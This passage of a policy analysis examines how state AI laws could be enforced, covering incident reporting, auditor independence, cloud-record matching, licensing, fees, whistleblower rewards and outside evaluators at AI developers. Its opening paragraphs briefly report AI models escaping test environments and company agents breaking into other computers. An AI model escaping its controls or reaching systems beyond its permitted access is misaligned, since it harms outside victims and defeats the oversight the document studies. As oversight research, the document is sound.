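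*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses in other platforms. Some of these may not have been reportable. Under the New York definition that Bot Mutiny quotes, a developer's loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. An AI agent that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone might not meet that test, although other parts of the definition could apply. A low number of reports could therefore mean that developers are hiding incidents or that the definition is narrow.

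California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that a break-in by the company's agents was the foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The outside victim of a break-in can report it, but when a developer understates a risk in a confidential assessment, there may be no outsider who knows enough to complain. New York's reporting duties have not begun, so the state cannot yet have enforced them.

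*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists how to triage incident reports among the decisions California still has to make. FinCEN's experience suggests that the state should decide this early. But a maximum fine of $1 million is unlikely to cause the excessive defensive reporting in Takáts's model. California is more likely to get too few reports, at least of incidents that could embarrass a developer or expose it to lawsuits.

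### Overseeing a handful of developers

With one official per developer, a state could check every large developer every year, keeping the coverage rate at 100 per cent, whereas it fell in the tax and pollution examples. The coverage rate matters less here than how much an official can learn from each check.

Pollution inspectors in Gujarat could repeat an auditor's measurement within days using the same kind of equipment. But testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon requires access to the model, a lot of computing and rare expertise, and two competent testers may get different results because they prompt it differently. Outsiders are even less able to observe how a developer uses an unreleased model internally. Who chooses and pays the auditor still matters, probably more than it did in Gujarat, because false results would be harder to expose.

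State AI offices are likely to run short of expertise before they run short of staff. New York City's consumer department missed most of the potential violations that the state comptroller's staff found in the same bias audits. State AI offices could repeat this failure if they hire people who can process a safety framework but cannot judge it. They must also compete with developers for staff. By the time *Trust but Verify* appeared, one of its contributors had moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, one to Anthropic and one to OpenAI. Three moves are weak evidence about the labour market, but they show the state and the companies it oversees hiring from the same small circle.

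Frontier developers are also unlikely to overestimate their risk of getting caught the way Uruguay's business owners did. A large AI company has lawyers who can see how many posts California's budget proposes. If enforcement weakens, these firms should notice sooner than a small shop would.

The small number of firms does have advantages. Officials will deal with the same companies for years, so they can bargain, remember which companies misled them and treat those more strictly, as Harrington's model recommends. Other developers will also notice a penalty against one of them, which may deter them, as Shimshack and Ward found with water-pollution fines.

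Because catastrophes are rare, a regulator of frontier AI could go many years without one and learn little about whether its rules were working. If ten developers each had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of a year without one would be about 90 per cent. If carelessness tripled each developer's risk, that chance would still be about 74 per cent. Researchers could detect worse conduct among American investment advisers because client complaints were fairly common.

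A high compliance rate is also less reassuring for frontier AI than for tax. A tax office that collects 90 per cent of what people owe is doing well, but if nine out of ten AI developers follow their safety frameworks and the tenth has the most dangerous model, the rule may have failed at its main purpose. New York's definition of catastrophic risk starts at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in property damage. The largest fine for a first violation is $1 million.

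### Companies that modify, deploy and host AI

Far more companies adapt frontier models, build products on them or run the data centres they need. The three state laws mostly don't cover these companies, but other rules cover some of them. Local Law 144 applies to employers that use hiring software, and the November 2026 export rule applies to some data centres. Kumar and Manning note that the AI Act's duties could also extend to companies that modify a model. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a covered model as a new one if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

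The earlier evidence on growth applies much more directly when a rule also covers companies that modify large models. Suppose 80 models are above a threshold and 50 different companies modify each one, making 4,000 firms. Ten officials who each make 20 checks a year would reach 5 per cent of them. If the number of modifiers doubled, that rate would halve, even if no new developer trained a large model.

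Many of these companies would not know that they were covered, just as small American companies did not know that the ownership register applied to them. An agency would have trouble finding them, because two companies can offer similar products when only one has modified its model enough to qualify. Wright and colleagues had the same difficulty when they looked for bias audits in New York. With thousands of companies covered, though, an agency could use random checks to estimate a meaningful compliance rate, which it could not do with ten. First visits helped among Norway's importers, and they might also do more good here than at a frontier developer whose lawyers already know the law.

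Data centres are a partial exception because they are large and use a lot of electricity, which makes them easier for an agency to find than a company fine-tuning a model on rented chips. Their operators are covered firms themselves, but they also keep customer records and could provide third-party reporting on their customers.

California may soon expand its rules from a small group of AI developers to a much larger one. The governor's November recommendations include baseline safety standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout a model's development, and power for the state to order a shutdown in an emergency. The governor has also told agencies to speed up two new laws on private verifiers and auditors, who could do some of the checking. If the legislature adopted the baseline standards in that form, the number of covered firms could jump from perhaps ten to thousands,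 regardless of the size of training runs.

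## Designs for AI rules under thin oversight

If California extended its rules from ten developers to thousands of AI companies, it could no longer afford an official for each. The damage to enforcement would depend on how much work each additional firm creates for the agency. An official can spend weeks deciding a licence application, but needs almost no time to process an extra line in a file that a cloud company already sends.

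### Covering fewer firms

Firms that a rule doesn't cover add no work for the regulator. Kumar and Manning forecast that a threshold that moves with the largest training run would keep the number of new models it covers steady, but a regulator would still have to measure computation. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) instead propose covering companies that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier.

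Ball and Ramakrishnan object to compute thresholds partly because of the staff time they would take up. A developer just below the threshold has every reason to dispute what counts toward it. For example, it could dispute whether repeated work counts twice when a failed training run is restarted from a saved copy, or whether running a model that keeps learning after release counts as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect regulators to respond by auditing training practices, which would use up staff time without making anyone safer. They also point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that outperformed many larger ones at coding but almost certainly fell below the usual thresholds. Caputo (2025) similarly warns that rules based on computation in the first stage of training could fail if developers improve their models by other means.

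*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), combines a compute test with a spending test. The law would apply to a developer that has trained or started training a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The regulator would regularly review the compute threshold.

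A spending threshold can go out of date, as the $10,000 threshold for cash reports did. A company that spends $30 million a year and raises that by 50 per cent a year will pass $100 million in three years, even if it stays far behind the leaders. A narrow rule also misses a company that does something dangerous while spending little, perhaps by modifying another developer's model. Legislators could let the agency add such a company by name, though the agency would first have to learn that the company exists.

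### Matching suppliers' records with developers' filings

Danish taxpayers hid almost none of the income that employers and other third parties reported, but more than a third of the income that no one else reported. An equivalent rule for AI would require cloud companies to name every customer that uses more than a set amount of computing, and chip makers to report large sales. Software would compare these names with the developers' own filings. Staff would review only the mismatches, so each additional developer would add little work.

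A frontier training run is hard for a supplier to overlook. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore takes about 69 million chip-hours, or 32,000 chips running for 90 days. At $2 per chip-hour, this costs about $140 million, and the supplier already measures the use to bill for it.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a limited form of supplier reporting, in which American cloud companies would report foreign customers that trained certain large models. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that rules based on training compute could fit together with rules on computing infrastructure. Nobody has tested how much supplier reports would improve AI developers' honesty.

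The Danish result probably overstates what third-party reports could achieve for AI rules. An employer knows which payments are wages, but a cloud company may not know whether its customer is training a model or running one for millions of users. The customer can also split its work between suppliers and subsidiaries. Some of the largest developers own their data centres, so the supplier and the covered firm are the same company. Chip makers' sales records would show that such a developer has the hardware, but not how it uses it.

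Automatic matching can also flag people who have done nothing wrong. Australia's Robodebt scheme spread welfare recipients' annual income evenly over the year, compared the result with what they had declared each fortnight, and billed them for the difference. An Australian court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. Regulators should therefore ask a developer about a mismatch in cloud records before imposing a fine. Asking takes staff time, so automatic matching saves less of it when more matches are wrong.

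### Auditors whom the developer does not choose

Auditors in Gujarat became far more accurate when researchers assigned them to plants by lottery, paid them from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. ARI proposes similar safeguards for AI. Developers would pay audit fees into a fund, and the regulator would pay auditors from it. The regulator would also limit how much of an auditor's income could come from one developer and require auditors to rotate.

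At first, government examiners would do all the examinations. Once enough private auditors had qualified to examine a particular type of risk, such as cyberattacks, each developer would have one government examiner and one private auditor of its own choosing for that risk. In the last phase, both would be private auditors; the government would assign one and the developer would choose the other. A large difference between their findings would trigger a review. Officials would always carry out some examinations themselves so that they could still repeat an auditor's work.

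Having two auditors amounts to backchecking every audit, whereas in Gujarat a fifth of visits were backchecked. It works only if the auditors reach their conclusions separately, and they may miss the same fault if they use the same standard tests. The auditor that the developer chooses also still has a reason to please its client. For each extra firm, the agency has to assign an auditor, compare two reports and occasionally settle a dispute. This is much less work than a full examination, but the agency needs people who can tell which auditor is right.

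ARI expects the government to struggle with the volume of examinations before it struggles with a lack of expertise. That could be true of a federal body with special powers to hire staff and set their pay. But New York City's consumer department reviewed bias audits for only 32 companies and still missed most of the potential violations.

### Private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from private regulators, which could impose requirements and collect fines. These regulators would compete for the companies' business.

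The danger is that companies would choose the most lenient regulator. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an earlier version of the proposal, would require each regulator to hold a government licence and show that its methods achieve outcomes set by the government. Regulators could then compete on price or convenience, but not by lowering safety standards.

Overseeing AI companies through private regulators keeps the government's workload low. If eight regulators oversee 200 companies, the government supervises only eight organisations, and the regulators can hire more staff as the industry grows. However, the government must be able to measure the outcomes. It can do this for common harms such as fraud, but a lax regulator could go years without a catastrophe, so officials would have to judge its methods instead. That requires much of the expertise that the government hoped to get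 from the private sector.

ARI's auditors could not make rules or impose penalties, and the government alone would decide whether a developer's safety standards were adequate. This would leave the agency with more work, but a bad auditor could do less damage than a bad regulator with those powers.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two developers began admitting outside evaluators in 2026, though no law required it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR and three other organisations, under considerably different terms.

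| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | – | Six |
| Duration | Eleven weeks for the first report | Six weeks | Four months |
| Payment to evaluator | None for the first report | None | – |
| What the developer can keep out of the report | Non-public information | Non-public information; any result on a model used only internally | Confidential information; unconfirmed statements by employees |
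| Can the evaluator say that restrictions affected its conclusions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

(A dash marks a missing figure.)

METR's staff at Anthropic have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. In a finding that matters to regulators, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded soon afterwards that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

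Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. When the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, White (2026), declined to provide the unredacted report, saying the information could help other developers move faster, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. The public has a conclusion from people who saw the data, which is more than a company's own statement offers, but nobody can run the kind of backcheck that kept auditors honest in Gujarat.

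OpenAI's terms are narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to that. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on any request for further access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. The unredacted findings will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and no public agency is listed as a recipient.

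Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly. One limit is that Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. An employee with a serious worry might well stay silent. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

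Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but thinks it falls well short of what Altman promised. He likens the work of Goodfire, the fourth organisation, to contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues more broadly against relying on such arrangements, saying that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), calls for evaluators to have no other significant business with the developer and to take no payment that depends on their findings, but these conditions don't cover social ties.

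Gyges is right about authority but goes too far in dismissing METR as a check. An evaluator makes some kinds of concealment harder if it can publish unwelcome conclusions and say when a company has withheld the evidence for them. But these evaluations add no work for an agency only because no agency is involved, and a developer with something to hide doesn't have to invite the evaluators. Legislators could keep the benefits of outside evaluation by requiring developers to give evaluators access and requiring that the full report go to officials who can act on it.

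### Licences and the case against them

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a proposal for rules on the most capable models, recommends risk assessments with thorough outside scrutiny and suggests that licences may be appropriate. Licensing would also help with firms that don't file, because a cloud company could refuse to rent 32,000 chips to a customer without a licence number.

An understaffed agency may leave reports unread under a reporting rule, but under a licensing rule it keeps applicants waiting. An agency that can decide 40 applications a year and receives 50 will have a backlog of 30 after three years, which is a nine-month wait. Officials under pressure may instead approve applications they have barely read. Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman found signs of this at the US patent office, where examiners get less time for each application when they are promoted. After promotion, they granted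 more patents, including more of doubtful validity. Someone approving a dangerous AI model has stronger reasons to be careful than a patent examiner, but faces similar pressure from a queue.

Opponents of licensing worry first about cost. If the 32,000 chips in the earlier example stood idle while a developer waited for a license, they would cost about $1.5 million a day, and 90 days of waiting would cost as much as the training run. Licensing also risks capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. Officials would need developers' help to write the tests, and established companies could press for requirements that they already meet and that would keep out competitors. A new company may have only one model to cover the cost of lawyers and safety staff, which a large company can spread over many products.

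The usual reply is that frontier developers are already rich. *Frontier AI Regulation* expects their models to cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so even a $1 million application would add less than 1 per cent to the cost. CSET notes that a high compute threshold automatically exempts smaller developers. Delay does less harm if the developer can use its chips for something else, or if the agency licenses the company every two years instead of each model. Capture can happen without licences too, since companies can also influence auditors and the officials who read reports. ARI would limit people's movement between developers and the bodies that examine them.

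This reply is convincing if the threshold rises with the frontier. Under a fixed threshold, ever smaller companies would need licences as training got cheaper, and both the queue and the barrier to entry would grow. However, entry may not be free even without a formal system. According to ARI, the Trump administration already regularly blocks releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. Developers then face the delays of licensing without published standards to prepare for.

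American merger law offers a compromise. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. They can then proceed unless officials ask for more information, which happens in only about 2 per cent of mergers. AI developers could similarly file their test results 30 days before releasing a model. Officials would check each filing briefly and examine only a few at length. An overstretched agency would let some dangerous models through, but it would not delay harmless ones.

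### Fees that rise with the number of firms

Fees can pay for the work each firm creates, though they don't reduce it. Companies House in Britain collects a fee for every new company, so its income grows with the register. In New York, large AI developers instead split the cost of the state's oversight office. Suppose the office costs $10 million a year. Ten developers would pay $1 million each, and fifty would pay $200,000 each for the same number of staff. With fifty developers, a fixed fee of $1 million each would raise the budget to $50 million.

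The fees also have to reach the agency. When American states took over the regulation of some investment advisers in 2012, the advisers' fees mostly didn't reach the state regulators. Even an agency that keeps its fees needs time to hire, so its staff will lag behind a sudden jump in the number of firms. A flat fee that is trivial for a frontier developer could ruin a small company that modifies models. A fee based on revenue or computing would avoid this, but the agency would then rely on the firms' own figures or on supplier reports.

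### Paying and protecting whistleblowers

An employee may know about a violation that appears in no filing. The American securities programme pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the money collected when their information leads to penalties above $1 million. The law also protects them from retaliation.

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies from 1996 to 2004, before that programme existed. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care and 14 per cent in other industries. In health care, another law often paid whistleblowers a share of the money recovered for the government. Health care may differ in other ways, such as how easily a nurse or clerk can recognise a false bill, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

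Tips create work as well as saving it. The SEC received about 25,000 in fiscal 2024, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them. Two people could also overwhelm an AI agency with ten staff unless it had a quick way to set aside bulk submissions.

ARI would protect AI whistleblowers but doesn't propose to pay them. Copying the securities programme into California's AI law would achieve little, because the programme pays only when penalties exceed $1 million, which is the law's maximum for a violation. Without that threshold, the largest reward for one violation would be $300,000, which may not persuade an engineer to risk a career and company shares worth far more. Under the EU's AI Act, a €30 million fine could support a reward of €3 million to €9 million. Under either law, rewards will work better at a large developer than at a company of five people, where the owner could easily guess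 who talked.

### Publishing the filings

When an agency publishes what firms file, journalists, researchers and competitors can check it at no cost to the agency. Campaigners found false owners in Britain's public company register this way. The three state AI laws rely partly on such outside checks by requiring developers to publish their safety frameworks. ARI would put every framework in a public catalogue.

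Outsiders can compare a developer's framework with its previous one, but they usually cannot tell whether the developer follows it, and they have no power to hold the developer to its promises. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that, within two years, all three leading developers retreated from their safety promises or found ways around them. Publication also gives firms a reason to hide bad results, as New York employers did with their bias audits.

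A small change would be to require every company that uses hiring software, or every company that rents a large amount of computing, to file either the required document or a signed statement explaining why the rule doesn't apply. Missing documents would then be easier to interpret than they were in New York, because outsiders could see which companies had filed neither. They would still need another source, such as cloud records, to know which companies should have filed.

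### AI that checks filings and AI that writes them

Software can search for firms that never filed, a task small staffs tend to drop first. France's tax authority used image recognition on aerial photographs of nine *départements* and found more than 20,000 undeclared swimming pools. An early version reportedly had an error rate of about 30 per cent, partly because it mistook solar panels for pools. Officials still had to check the software's findings, but it spared them from searching every garden.

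An inspector can see a swimming pool from the air whatever the owner writes on a form, but the company being checked supplies all the text in a safety report. Thin or contradictory paperwork used to expose a careless firm. Now the firm can have an AI model write a polished safety framework in minutes and revise the draft until another model finds nothing wrong. Reports that take less work to write also encourage defensive filing, as in Takáts's model of banks.

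Suppose 200 firms each file four reports a year, and 40 of the 800 reports conceal a violation. Software that catches 80 per cent of the violations and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other reports will flag 108 reports, 32 of them correctly. Staff can investigate 108 reports far more easily than they can read 800. But if firms learn to write reports that get past the software, and it catches only 20 per cent of violations, staff will investigate 84 reports and find eight violations.

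If the software flagged fewer reports, the agency could not tell from that alone whether firms had improved or the software was missing more violations. To find out, it would have to investigate a random sample of the reports that the software passed. AI is therefore likely to help an agency most by comparing a firm's filings with records that the firm didn't write, such as a cloud company's bills.

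### Twenty firms and two hundred

The two designs below give the agency the same staff. In the first, firms report and the agency examines as many firms as it can. In the second, the agency assigns auditors to examine every firm each year and repeats some of their audits.

A hypothetical agency has 12 examiners who each work 46 weeks a year, or 552 staff-weeks. Reading one firm's reports, or its auditor's, takes one staff-week a year. A full examination takes 27.5 staff-weeks, the same as METR's first report on Anthropic, which according to Bot Mutiny occupied about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. METR was studying one question at one very large company, so a complete examination of a frontier developer could take longer, and one of a small firm could take much less time.

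| | 20 firms | 200 firms |
|---|---|---|
| Staff-weeks spent reading | 20 | 200 |
| Examinations or repeat audits the agency can make | 19 | 13 |
| Firms examined, agency working alone | 95% | 6% |
| Firms examined, with assigned auditors | 100% | 100% |
| Audits the agency repeats | 95% | 6% |

With 20 firms, the auditors mostly duplicate what the agency can do itself. With 200, an agency working alone reaches each firm about once in sixteen years. An agency that repeats some of the auditors' work covers an equally small share of audits, but it is checking the auditors, who are fewer than the firms. If each audit organisation has ten clients, there are 20 organisations, and the agency can check 13 of them a year by repeating one audit from each. If a repeat audit always exposes a false one, an organisation that falsifies all its audits has about a 65 per cent chance of being caught that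 year. If it falsifies only one, the chance is about 6 per cent, so the penalty has to threaten its whole business.

Auditing 200 firms would take about 120 full-time auditors, or twenty teams the size of METR's at Anthropic. If each auditor costs $400,000 a year, the average fee is about $240,000 per firm. That is a minor expense for a developer with $500 million in revenue, but a significant one for a start-up. It is also uncertain whether 120 people with the right skills would take the job.

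Better detection also creates more cases. If one firm in ten has a serious violation, the agency working alone finds about one a year among 200 firms, while honest auditors could find 20. At ten staff-weeks each, those 20 cases would take 200 staff-weeks and leave time for only five or six full repeat audits. The agency could instead repeat a randomly chosen fifth of the tests in each audit it checks, which would take 5.5 staff-weeks per audit. It could then make 27 checks a year, enough to cover every audit organisation at least once. These checks would probably expose an auditor that had invented a whole report, but they would miss a single altered test four times out of five.
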